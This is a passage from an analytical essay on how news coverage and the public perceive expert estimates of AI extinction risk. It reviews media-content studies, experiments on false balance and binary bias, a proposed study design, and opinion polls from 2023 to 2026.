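| March 2023 | Essay in TIME | Yudkowsky | None; everyone dies if anyone builds superhuman AI in present conditions | None |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Hundreds of signatories | None | None |
| June 2023 | Essay on AI saving the world | Andreessen | None; "a profound category error" | None |
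| June 2023 | Fortune story by Taylor | Chief executives; LeCun | None in the headline; "preposterously ridiculous" | Poll of chief executives |
| June 2023 | Munk Debate | Bengio and Tegmark; LeCun and Mitchell | None in the motion | Audience vote, 67 to 33 at the start |
| January 2024 | Headlines on the AI Impacts survey | The surveyed researchers | 5%, or "at least" 10% in VentureBeat | The median, usually as the chance of being wiped out |
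| June 2024 | Business Insider story by Altchek | Yampolskiy | 99.9% within a hundred years | The 5% median; Fridman's 1–20% |
| September 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Yudkowsky and Soares | None; the title is the claim | University College London survey, in the reply by Karanam |
| September 2026 | Explainer by Scribner | Yampolskiy, LeCun, Musk, Amodei, Hinton | From "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" to 99.99% | Hinton's 10–20%; no survey figure in her list |
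| September 2026 | Coxon's resignation | Hubinger | Over 10%, extinction within ten years | No survey median in Axios, the L.A. Times or Scripps News |
| November 2026 | Interview on TVW | Scher; LeCun | About 10% | The median, as the chance that AI "kills us all" |
| November 2026 | Nordic survey in Omni | 50 researchers and experts | 60–80% from three of them | Three groups described, no median |

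In the TVW interview, the median is the alarming side of the story. Scher, who works for an organisation that wants AI development to stop, cites it as a reason for concern, and LeCun offers reassurance. A story can therefore include a middle estimate without anybody recognising it as one. Researchers coding this story would record a moderate estimate if they went by its figures, but a two-sided debate if they went by its structure.

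The table over-represents extreme views because predictions of near-certain extinction and flat dismissals of the risk get repeated, criticised and remembered, while accurate stories about a median estimate are soon forgotten. This would be true even if accurate stories outnumbered the others ten to one.

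## What counts of news content show

Extinction was a minor topic in English-language news about AI between 2022 and 2024, although the tone of AI news became more alarmed after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The researchers behind both findings chose articles by keyword, so an obscure story about experts' median estimate of the risk was as likely to enter their samples as a famous one about an estimate of 99.9 percent. But they recorded only topics and tone, not the probabilities that experts gave, so their counts can't show whether the press overstates the extremes of expert opinion.

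### How often extinction comes up

The widest count comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched a global news database for 41 AI keywords and collected the full text of 42,853 articles that national outlets in 27 countries published in English between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, picked out the articles that described an effect of AI and wrote a one-sentence summary of each harm. The model found 47,731 harms in 16,312 articles.

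Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand. They started from an existing list of AI risks and added categories for harms that didn't fit it. One of the new categories was existential risk, meaning the possible extinction of humanity or collapse of civilisation because of AI. GPT-4o then sorted the rest of the summaries, giving each harm a single category. An article counts towards every category its harms fall into, so the middle column of the table adds up to more than 100 percent.

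| Category | Share of the 16,312 articles | Share of the 47,731 harms |
|---|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, deception, elections) | 50.6% | 31.1% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, bias, copyright) | 32.9% | 19.2% |
| Cognitive (mental health, over-reliance, loss of creativity) | 14.2% | 7.0% |
| Content safety (abuse material, hate speech, violent content) | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| Existential | 7.2% | 3.5% |
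| Environmental | 1.9% | 1.2% |

About 1,180 articles mentioned an existential risk, which is 7.2 percent of the articles about harms but only 2.8 percent of all the AI articles in the collection. The low share matches the prediction of the crowding-out argument for understatement, and it fits badly with Karanam's remark that headlines had been "full of" extinction warnings. It doesn't refute her, because the count treats a passing mention the same as a headline, and she may have been thinking of the most prominent stories.

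Press coverage looks roughly proportionate by Karanam's own benchmark, a University College London survey in which 3 percent of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. Existential risk made up 3.5 percent of the harms in the news count. The news category is also broader, since it includes loss of control and misaligned AI, which Karanam coded separately. The comparison is loose because mentioning a harm is different from naming it as one's greatest worry, but it gives no sign that the press was several times more preoccupied with extinction than researchers were.

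GPT-4o's classification errors could make the 7.2 percent figure too high or too low. The model's printed instructions describe the existential category as unequal access to AI, apparently because of a copying mistake. The category's name seems to have been enough for the model to identify existential harms, because it found 36 of the 38 that the researchers had labelled existential by hand. But a quarter of the harms it called existential belonged elsewhere. If it made the same mistakes throughout, the true share would be nearer 6 percent. The model also recognised only about 5 of the 97 statements that the researchers thought described no harm. Some of the 16,312 articles may therefore not be about harms, and removing them would raise the existential share.

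The share of articles on AI harms that mentioned existential risk varied by region and by the outlet's politics. It was about 9 percent in Europe and the Middle East and 6.7 percent in North America. Worldwide, it was 9.1 percent for outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates as right-wing and 6.8 percent for those it rates as left-wing. It was 23.1 percent for right-wing outlets in Australia and New Zealand, but the sample contained few of their articles.

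In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same three researchers, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), looked more closely at national and political differences. They used the same database and period as in their first study, so the second is not independent confirmation. It covers 12,385 articles on AI's negative impacts from 105 outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Nearly two thirds are American. GPT-4o sorted 36,793 harms into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of risks. Its labels agreed with the researchers' hand labels much more often than in the first study.

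That scheme has no separate domain for extinction, which falls mostly under "AI system safety, failures & limitations". This domain appeared in 14 percent of articles in Australia, 20 percent in the United States and 21 percent in Israel, but it also covers chatbots with weak safeguards, decisions nobody can explain and the welfare of AI systems. Reading the American figure as the share of articles about extinction would overstate that share about threefold, judging by the 6.7 percent for North America in the first study.

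In articles about AI safety, Allaham and colleagues found that left-leaning American outlets wrote about systems that lacked capability or robustness, while right-leaning ones concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control over civilisation. Readers of different newspapers could therefore form quite different ideas of what "AI safety" means, even if the papers covered it equally often.

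Both studies leave out most paywalled journalism. The researchers obtained the text of only about a quarter of the articles they wanted for the first study, and between a fifth and a sixth for the second.

### How the tone changed after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India, and extracted the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. Software then labelled each sentence with the frames, or kinds of situation, that its words evoke. "Warning", for instance, evokes a frame with a speaker, a message and perhaps an audience.

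The researchers listed frames about danger and related ones about deception, weapons and crime. At least one appeared in 37.7 percent of articles before the launch and 44.8 percent after. Later articles also mentioned AI more often, 11.8 times on average instead of 8.8, so each had more chances to contain a danger frame. That can't explain the whole rise, because danger frames also grew from 1.76 to 2.19 percent of all frames.

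The number of articles changed far more than their tone. The monthly average in the sample went from 132 to 842. Multiplying by the shares above, articles with danger language went from about 50 a month to about 377, more than seven times as many. People who felt that the news had suddenly filled up with AI threats were right, but mostly because it had filled up with AI. (The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the growth could be somewhat exaggerated.)

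A sentence can have a danger frame without presenting AI as the danger, as when it describes software that catches fraudsters. To check for this, two people read 400 of the sentences, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other in 31 and 67.5 percent. Ryazanov and colleagues trace much of the change to specific abuses such as fraud. The share of sentences about very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 by the other's. Talk of extinction would probably fall into that group, but so would any vague remark about "AI risks".

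The sample ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement, so it can show that alarm was already rising by then but misses nearly all the coverage of the statement. None of the counts above covers the autumn of 2026, when Coxon's resignation put extinction on front pages, so the 2.8 percent figure may be far too low for that period.

### Which themes and which people

Other studies examine how reporters tell the story. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises an article by João C. Magalhães and Rik Smit on coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. They found that the newspapers repeatedly presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. This matches neither of the two futures Weiss-Blatt complained of, although three leading newspapers are a small part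 of the press. All three also commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change, which conveys how bad the outcome could be but not how likely it is.

Brigitte Nerlich (2023) did a narrower search for *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a University of Nottingham blog post. On 8 June 2023 she searched a newspaper archive for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005 and read the 200 or so from British newspapers, the earliest from 2007. She didn't code them, and her results can't be used to calculate their share of AI coverage because the search returned only articles containing the phrase. It would also miss sceptics who never used those words.

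Her survey is most useful for showing how few people the coverage relied on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the astronomer Martin Rees and Elon Musk appear repeatedly, and Hinton joins them in 2023. Rees is hard to place in either camp because he wrote that AI posed a threat on the scale of a pandemic but would not bring the death of humanity.

An earlier count supports this. Ryazanov and colleagues report that Brennen and colleagues examined 30 years of American and British coverage and found that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the media space, an average of 7 percent each. If one scholar with that average share were near-certain of doom, the view would get more space than its support among surveyed researchers, which is at most 5 percent. If none of the ten were, the view would hardly appear. When so few people get most of the coverage, it can misrepresent the field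 in either direction even if no editor prefers extremes.

Many of the people quoted aren't researchers. Nielsen describes a 2018 count of British coverage in which 33 percent of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The news may therefore differ from the AI Impacts surveys partly because journalists quote different people from those the surveys ask.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, report that Gilardi and colleagues examined the volume and sentiment of AI news and proposed four narratives. These are existential risk, "effective accelerationism" (the view that AI development should go faster), immediate societal risks, and balanced risks. A balanced narrative is probably one that takes several kinds of risk seriously, which doesn't require a moderate estimate of extinction risk. A person can take several risks seriously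 and still put extinction at 60 percent. Anthis and colleagues give no figures for how common each narrative is. Allaham and colleagues cite the Gilardi paper among research that found little evidence of the news media succumbing to doomsday rhetoric.

None of these researchers recorded the probabilities that articles quote or where each quoted expert stands on extinction, so their work does not test whether coverage overrepresents the extremes of expert opinion. The 7.2 percent in the table would be the same whether all 1,180 articles that mentioned existential risk had quoted Yampolskiy or the survey median.

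### The overrepresentation ratio

The overrepresentation ratio turns the comparison between quoted and surveyed estimates into a number for each range:

overrepresentation ratio = (share of quoted figures in the range) ÷ (share of researchers' answers in the range)

A ratio of 1 means the press quotes such estimates in proportion to how common they are, and a ratio of 0.5 means it quotes them half as often as that.

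In the example below, the survey shares are rough figures from the AI Impacts results, and **all the news numbers are invented**. Suppose researchers collect 200 quoted figures, then add 100 statements from the same articles that give no number. Of those statements, 60 flatly deny the risk and 40 predict that everyone will die.

| Estimate | Surveyed researchers | Figures only (200, invented) | Ratio | Figures and statements (300, invented) | Ratio |
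|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | 25% | 20 (10%) | 0.4 | 80 (27%) | 1.1 |
| Above 1%, below 10% | 24% | 50 (25%) | 1.0 | 50 (17%) | 0.7 |
| 10% to below 25% | 25% | 80 (40%) | 1.6 | 80 (27%) | 1.1 |
| 25% to below 90% | 21% | 20 (10%) | 0.5 | 20 (7%) | 0.3 |
| 90% or more | 5% | 30 (15%) | 3.0 | 70 (23%) | 4.7 |
| Both ends together | 30% | 50 (25%) | 0.8 | 150 (50%) | 1.7 |

If only figures are counted, this imaginary press quotes near-certain doom three times too often and near-zero estimates less than half as often as it should, which would support the complaint that coverage overstates doom. But the two ends together are slightly underrepresented, so a researcher who combined them would conclude that the press doesn't favour extremes. If the coding rule is changed to include statements, the two ends take up half of the coverage in the same articles instead of 30 percent, and the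 complaint about a missing middle looks right.

The ratio for near-certain doom is a minimum because it uses 5 percent, the highest share consistent with the survey evidence. With the 1.7 percent from the earlier illustration about who replies to surveys, the figures-only ratio would be nearly 9. The near-zero ratio is a maximum because at least a quarter of researchers are in that group. Ratios also exaggerate gaps in small groups. In the figures-only count, near-certain estimates are 10 percentage points too common and near-zero estimates are 15 points too rare, so the shortage of sceptics is the larger distortion in absolute terms.

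### A design for the missing study

The study would need two samples. A random sample of all AI articles would show how often extinction comes up, but at a rate of 2.8 percent, a team would have to read about 18,000 articles to find 500 that mention it. To study the estimates that articles quote, it would take less work to search for articles about extinction. The search terms would have to go well beyond "existential risk" and include "wipe out humanity", "p(doom)" and phrases that sceptics use, such as "doomer" or "killer robots". A narrower search would leave out one end of the debate.

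Both samples should run from January 2023 to the end of 2026 and take a fixed number of articles from each month, because September 2026 could otherwise supply most of the material. Licensed archives would add the paywalled newspapers missing from the existing studies. Including outlets in several languages would show whether the pattern is limited to the English-language press.

For each person quoted in an article, coders would record:

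- the probability, or the exact words if there is no number
- the outcome, the period and any condition attached
- the person's occupation, and whether they do AI research
- whether the estimate appears in the headline, near the top or further down
- whether the article also reports a survey of researchers

The study should count each person once per article, so that a 99.9 percent estimate repeated in the headline and the body isn't counted twice. It should also report a second count that includes each person only once across all articles. If the near-certain ratio were high in the first count and close to 1 in the second, journalists would be quoting a few extreme people repeatedly rather than quoting many different ones.

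The five ranges in the example would work as probability bands because their edges match the shares available from the surveys. Many estimates are round numbers, so coders also have to handle the edges as the survey shares do, with exactly 10 percent in the upper band. When an estimate is itself a range, coders should use the midpoint, which puts Hinton's 10 to 20 percent at 15. A survey median needs its own category because it summarizes hundreds of people's answers, and an article that prints it beside an outlier gives readers a way to judge the outlier.

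The main comparison should include only estimates of something close to the survey's outcome that have no time limit. Hubinger's ten-year estimate would go into a separate count.

Articles with no figure are the hardest to code, as the invented example suggests. Discarding them would lose Andreessen, the book title and most of the critics in the CNN wire story. Coders can safely assign only the two extremes to probability bands. "Impossible" belongs at or below 1 percent, and "everyone will die" belongs at 90 or above unless the speaker attaches a condition. "Unlikely" could mean 0.1 percent or 20, so coders should leave it in words. People who refuse to estimate need a separate category, which has no counterpart in the survey shares. The study should publish the ratios both with figures only and with the clear statements added. If the two disagree, the answer depends on how one counts statements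 without figures.

Rees would be hard to classify under these rules. He denied that AI would end humanity, so he belongs in the near-zero band for extinction, but listing him as unworried would be misleading given his pandemic comparison. Recording which outcome each estimate refers to avoids that mistake.

Two people should independently code several hundred articles before a language model handles the rest, and they should check the model's errors in each band. A model that is right on average can still fail in the smallest band, which matters most here. The sample must also be large enough for that band. With 200 independent figures, an observed near-certain share of 15 percent would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so the ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 4. The true margin would be wider because real figures aren't independent. One interview with Yampolskiy, for example, can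 produce a dozen stories.

An unweighted count of articles is the right one for judging journalists, because it gives every editorial decision the same weight. To judge what the public sees, a story with a million readers should count for more than one with a thousand. Ryazanov and colleagues removed 4,827 complete or near-complete copies from the 15,539 articles they first collected, which makes sense for studying what reporters write. A study of what the public sees should keep them, because people read reprinted wire stories too. Total visits to a website are a poor stand-in for the readers of one article, so researchers would need page views from the publishers, who may not want to share them. If the publishers refused, the unweighted ratio should be the main result, with a version weighted by website traffic beside it.

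## What audiences conclude from two opposed experts

In experiments on film reviews, economics and vaccines, people who read two opposed opinions underestimated how much experts agreed. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on p(doom). Pollsters have asked how much the public fears AI, but apparently not what people think AI researchers believe. The argument that two-sided coverage misleads people about extinction risk therefore depends on evidence from other subjects, and only part of that evidence applies to AI.

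### Three conclusions a listener could draw

Suppose a radio programme interviews one AI researcher who puts the risk at 99 percent and another who puts it at 0. A listener who knows nothing else about the field could draw several conclusions.

A viewer could average the two experts' figures and get 49.5 percent. Averaging independent guesses makes sense only if they come from a fair sample of the field, and the producer picked these two experts because they are far apart. Any such pair averages about 50 percent, whether the typical researcher would say 1 percent or 60, so the viewer can't use the average to estimate what the field thinks.

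A listener could treat a panel of two opposed experts as a small poll and conclude that half of all experts hold each view. Producers choose guests to represent the sides of a dispute, and a listener who knows that may assume the sides are about the same size.

Or she could decide that nobody knows. This is the most defensible of the three conclusions, since Hinton and LeCun both call such figures wild guesses. But that doesn't make every guess equally common among researchers or the risk small. "Nobody knows" can also lead back to the first conclusion, since people often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea.

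| Conclusion | What it implies | What surveyed researchers answered |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is the average of the two figures | About 50% | Median of 5% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024; means of 16.2% and 18.3% |
| Half of the experts hold each view | 50% near certainty, 50% near zero, nobody between | At most 5% near certainty, at least 25% near zero, most between |
| Nobody knows | No estimate has more support than any other | Half gave 10% or more in December 2024, but very few gave 90% or more |

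A listener can misjudge the risk from AI by averaging the two guests' estimates without also wrongly believing that experts form two equal camps, or make the second mistake without the first. She might know that most researchers fall between the two guests and still settle on 50 percent. Or she might believe the guest she already agreed with and ignore the other, in which case the programme hardly changes her own estimate but may leave her thinking that half the profession is foolish.

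### Opposed comments beside an exact vote count

In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, the psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) made these mistakes easier to avoid by giving every participant a full count of the experts on each side. Some participants also read one comment from each side. If they had used the count properly, the comments would not have changed their picture of expert opinion.

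His first three experiments used ten films from 2013, five that critics agreed were good and five that divided them. American participants recruited online saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each film had received, but not its title, and estimated its overall score from 0 to 100. One group also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labelled as such.

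The opposed excerpts made the good films look a little more like the mediocre ones. The effect was small in the first two experiments and larger in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt before giving their estimate. In that experiment, people who saw only the counts gave the good films an average of 88.9 and the mediocre ones 53.8, while those who also read the opposed excerpts gave 84.0 and 53.5. The excerpts changed participants' impression of the critics much more than their estimates. The average rating of how much the critics agreed with one another was 3.63 with the counts alone and 2.53 with the opposed excerpts, a large drop relative to the usual differences between participants.

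Koehler was measuring how well people distinguished good films from mediocre ones, but he discarded the answers of those who barely did. If the opposed excerpts confused some of those people, the true effect is larger than he reported.

A fourth experiment used the views of economists, whose disagreements are closer to those in the news. Each of 393 participants saw one statement and the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed with it, disagreed or were uncertain. The panel was nearly unanimous on two statements. For example, 93 percent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules, and 2 percent disagreed. The panel was split on the other two. For example, 38 percent agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36 percent disagreed.

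Reading one comment from each side made participants perceive less agreement among economists on the near-unanimous issues, but hardly changed their perception on the divided ones. It also made them less likely to think that economists agreed enough on the near-unanimous issues to guide government policy. That judgement depended on the order of the comments, averaging 3.25 out of 5 when the comment agreeing with the statement came first and 2.87 when the dissenting one did. Whether the percentages came before or after the comments made no reliable difference.

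Koehler also asked participants how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement. This was the only question on which the opposed comments had no statistically reliable effect. It is also the closest to asking how many experts hold a view, so the evidence that opposed comments distort people's estimates of that number is weaker than the evidence that they create a general impression of disagreement.

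Koehler offers several explanations, and his experiments don't show which are correct. One is that people are bad at allowing for how somebody selected the evidence they see. In an older experiment he cites, participants watched an interview with a cruel prison guard and thought worse of prison guards in general, even when they knew he was unusually cruel. A pair of opposed comments may also lead people to divide opinion into two sides and then estimate something closer to an even split. Or the disagreement itself may make everything seem less certain. These explanations roughly match the three conclusions the radio listener could draw, and more than one could be correct.

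### False balance when readers have no count

News stories rarely include a complete count of experts' views, so experiments without one are closer to what readers usually see. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four kinds of article. One gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one gave only claims against it, one gave only claims for it, and one was unrelated. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided. Scientists had already discredited the link, so this was false balance in the strict sense.

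Opposed experts often make a consensus seem less certain, but not on every subject. Koehler describes a 2004 experiment by Corbett and Durfee in which adding a dissenting expert's comment to a news article had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed, although mentioning other studies with opposite results did. In a 2012 experiment by Jensen and Hurley, reading two news articles that disagreed made the science seem less certain on one issue and more certain on another.

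Dissent can also matter when readers know that few experts share it. In a 2014 survey experiment, the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental policy. Support for a policy is different from beliefs about what scientists think. Some participants may have understood the balance of opinion and decided that a few doubters were reason enough to wait.

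### Sorting every estimate into one of two piles

Koehler's participants saw opinions that were already labeled "agree" or "disagree". A p(doom) estimate is a number, so a listener could notice that 20 percent is much closer to 0 than to 99, but research on binary bias suggests that many listeners won't.

*The Binary Bias* (Fisher and Keil, 2018) reports six studies with 1,851 people in total. In one of them, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information*, 605 participants read 17 claims about how two things were related. One claim might be that a new medication made hunger twice as likely, and another that it made hunger four times less likely. Participants then chose a rating that summed up the evidence. If they had weighed each claim properly, "four times less likely" would have counted for more than "twice as likely".

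People's ratings followed what Fisher and Keil call an imbalance score, which is the number of claims on one side minus the number on the other, with strong and weak claims counted equally. The first claim people read also influenced their ratings.

In Scribner's list of five estimates, LeCun is near zero, Hinton, Musk and Amodei are between 10 and 25 percent, and Yampolskiy is at 99.99 percent. A reader who sorts them by whether they think extinction is more likely than not counts one above the line and four below, a score of minus 3, and concludes that experts mostly aren't worried. Another reader sorts them by whether they think there is a real danger. Four do and one doesn't, so the score is plus 3 and he concludes that experts are alarmed. Neither conclusion would change if Yampolskiy had said 60 percent.

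When one guest warns of the risk and another dismisses it, the score is always 0. If a producer replaced the guest at 99 percent with one at 20 percent, near the upper quartile of researchers' answers, a listener with a strong binary bias would still conclude that experts are evenly split. On this account, pairing opposed guests misleads audiences more than choosing extreme ones does. But Fisher and Keil asked participants to sum up evidence, not to describe the opinions of a profession, and nobody has tested the prediction with p(doom).

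### What carries over when experts have no consensus

AI researchers largely agree on some of the claims that guests debate, and false balance can hide that agreement. Koehler's work seems relevant to those claims, but not to the size of the risk, on which researchers have no consensus. The opposed comments he showed people did little harm on issues where economists really were divided.

| Claim | Support among surveyed researchers | Nearest case in Koehler's economics experiment |
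|---|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment is nearly certain (90% or more) | At most 5% | Near-unanimous, against the claim |
| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% of Field's 111 experts | Leaning towards near-unanimous |
| The risk is at least 10% | 51% in December 2024 | Divided |

If the pattern in the economics experiment holds for AI, a debate over whether the risk is closer to 5 or 15 percent would mislead few people about how divided researchers are, but a debate over whether extinction is nearly certain would make it seem that half the field holds a rare view.

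In the film experiments, reading opposed reviews lowered the scores of good films, which were near 90, but barely changed those of mediocre films, perhaps because they were already near the middle of the scale. The typical p(doom) answer, 5 or 10 percent, is about as far below the middle as a good film's score is above it. Hearing opposed guests could therefore raise a listener's idea of the typical estimate, even though researchers disagree a great deal.

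We can only guess how far two opposed experts would pull a reader's estimate towards 50 percent. In the three film experiments, people who read opposed excerpts rated the good films between 4 and 13 percent of the way from the control group's rating to 50. If a reader who knew the survey median of 5 percent moved by the same proportion, she would end up between about 7 and 11 percent. That is a small move on the whole scale, but it could double her estimate. The calculation assumes that the story gave her the median, which much of the coverage of Coxon's resignation didn't. A reader who had only the two experts to go on might move much further.

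AI also differs from vaccines in that experts do disagree widely about extinction risk. A listener would be right to conclude this but wrong to think that the experts form two equal camps. Koehler asked people how much experts agreed, and someone who pictured two camps could give the same answer as someone who pictured a wide spread. An experiment on p(doom) would need questions about how expert opinion is distributed as well as how much experts disagree.

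### Experiments with news about AI

Researchers have tested how people respond to news about AI and extinction, but they have mostly measured fear. The largest test, reported in Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), involved 10,800 participants in three online experiments. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, publicly recording their plans in advance. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

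Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. Participants were still much more worried about the immediate harms. The result counts against the Distraction Argument as it applies to the public. It doesn't address Richards and colleagues' point about legislators, because voters can worry about both kinds of risk more easily than a parliament can pass laws on both.

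*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a related result from testing campaign messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. People can apparently accept that AI might kill everyone and still find that risk a poor reason to act.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, tested real news items in April 2023. Seven groups of 50 Americans each read or watched one item and estimated, before and after, the chance that AI would cause human extinction. The average estimate rose in every group.

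| Item | Rise in the average estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's essay in TIME | 11 |
| Items from CNBC and CNN | 9 each |
| An Economist item; a Fox News video | About 8 each |
| An essay in TIME by Barten and Yampolskiy; a Fox News article | About 4 each |

Yudkowsky's essay, the most alarming prominent piece of that spring, raised people's average estimate the most. But Yampolskiy, whose own estimates are the highest regularly cited, co-wrote one of the two items that raised it least. With 50 people per item, some of these differences could be chance. The median estimate changed least for CNN, the two Fox News items and the essay Yampolskiy co-wrote, which suggests that a few people who raised their answers a lot account for much of the rise in those items' averages.

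The design also makes the rises hard to interpret. The study had no comparison group that read something unrelated, and participants answered the same question about extinction before and after reading an article on it, so they could have guessed what the organisers hoped to see. The Observatory acknowledges that it measured only short-term effects.

Its figures for what people thought before they read anything avoid that problem. Participants listed three events that could cause human extinction in the next century. The share who mentioned AI rose from about 6.9 percent in December 2022 to 12.3 percent in April 2023. The Observatory calls this growth of 178 percent, but the second figure is 178 percent of the first, so the growth was 78 percent. Ryazanov and colleagues found that articles about AI multiplied during the same period.

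### An audience that began near 50 percent

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is the AI study that comes closest to testing a two-sided presentation. Kestin and Soares surveyed people who came to hear Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to him in a conversation of about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed the survey both before and after the event.

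The question was nearly the same as the one AI Impacts asked researchers, but people chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number. The median answer before the event was the 40 to 60 percent range, whose midpoint is ten times the researchers' 2023 median. The average, using each range's midpoint, was 50.5 percent.

A figure so close to 50 is consistent with people averaging the two ends of the debate, but the survey can't distinguish this from other explanations. The respondents had chosen to spend an evening on a book that predicts human extinction. They were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, which raises the estimate of anyone who expects governments to step in. The middle range was also labeled "roughly a coin flip", which would attract people who didn't know.

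After the event, the median rose to the 60 to 80 percent range and the average rose to 56.9. Most people, 54 of the 89, didn't change their answer. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their answer and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their answer and none raised it. Participants' confidence in their estimates also rose slightly, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

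People's estimates did not stay near 50 and their confidence did not fall, which suggests that hearing both sides did not make them retreat to the middle or give up on knowing. But the event was a weak test of the two-guest format, because Kestin raised other people's objections and nobody on stage defended an opposing estimate of his own. Soares was also both the speaker and one of the two people who ran the study. The Munk Debate did set two experts against two others, and only a few percent of the audience changed sides, moving towards the sceptics.

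No experiment in this group combines all the features that the question about audiences needs.

| Experiment | Did people see opposed views? | Was it about AI and extinction? | Did it ask what experts believe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koehler, films and economics | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dixon and Clarke | Yes, in one of four groups | No | Yes |
| Fisher and Keil | Yes | No | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Different groups saw different headlines | Yes | No |
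| Existential Risk Observatory | One item per person | Yes | No |
| Kestin and Soares | Partly, through the moderator | Yes | No |

A cheap experiment could test what audiences conclude from two opposed experts. A team could randomly assign people to watch a debate between a guest who puts the risk at 99 percent and one who puts it at 0, watch an interview with a researcher who says 10 percent, read the survey results, or do something unrelated. Everyone would then answer an adapted version of Koehler's question, such as "Out of 100 AI researchers, how many would put the risk at 1 percent or less, how many at 90 percent or more, and how many in between?" Someone who concluded that there are two camps would write something like 50, 50 and 0.

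### Polls measure fear, not beliefs about experts

Polls show that many Americans are frightened of AI, but this is different from what they think AI researchers believe. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 20,810 American adults, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, in which 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity.

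Several pollsters returned to the subject after Coxon's resignation in September 2026. According to the same blog post, Public First, polling for Politico, asked 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September how great the risk was that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people and want to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

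Other poll questions from that month were about the pace and control of AI, not extinction. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) covers a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a poll of 1,277 adults by Reuters and Ipsos.

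| Poll | When | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 19% very, 27% somewhat |
| Yahoo News and YouGov | October 2025 | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Politico and Public First | September 2026 | Risk that AI will someday destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Reuters and Ipsos | September 2026 | Slowing AI development | 55% a good thing, 13% a bad thing |
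| AP and NORC | September 2026 | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concern about a threat to human survival | 73% concerned |

The 46 and 73 percent in the extinction rows can't be read as a rise, because the pollsters used different words, and "concerned" is a much weaker answer than "likely". SmarterArticles claims that the news of September 2026 "did move the numbers", but supports this with the Politico poll, for which it gives no earlier round. In the Reuters poll, which did repeat a question, the share of people who said AI was having a negative effect on society went from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, a change small enough to be chance in a sample of that size.

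Headlines about polls have the same weakness as headlines about p(doom). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered the Politico poll, in which 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk and 37 percent saw a risk greater than moderate.

Among the public, 17 percent called the destruction of humanity almost certain, while at most 5 percent of surveyed researchers put the risk at 90 percent or more. The public therefore seems to hold the extreme view more often than researchers do, though choosing a phrase and writing down a percentage aren't strictly comparable. Media coverage, films, or a general distrust of technology companies could explain the difference.

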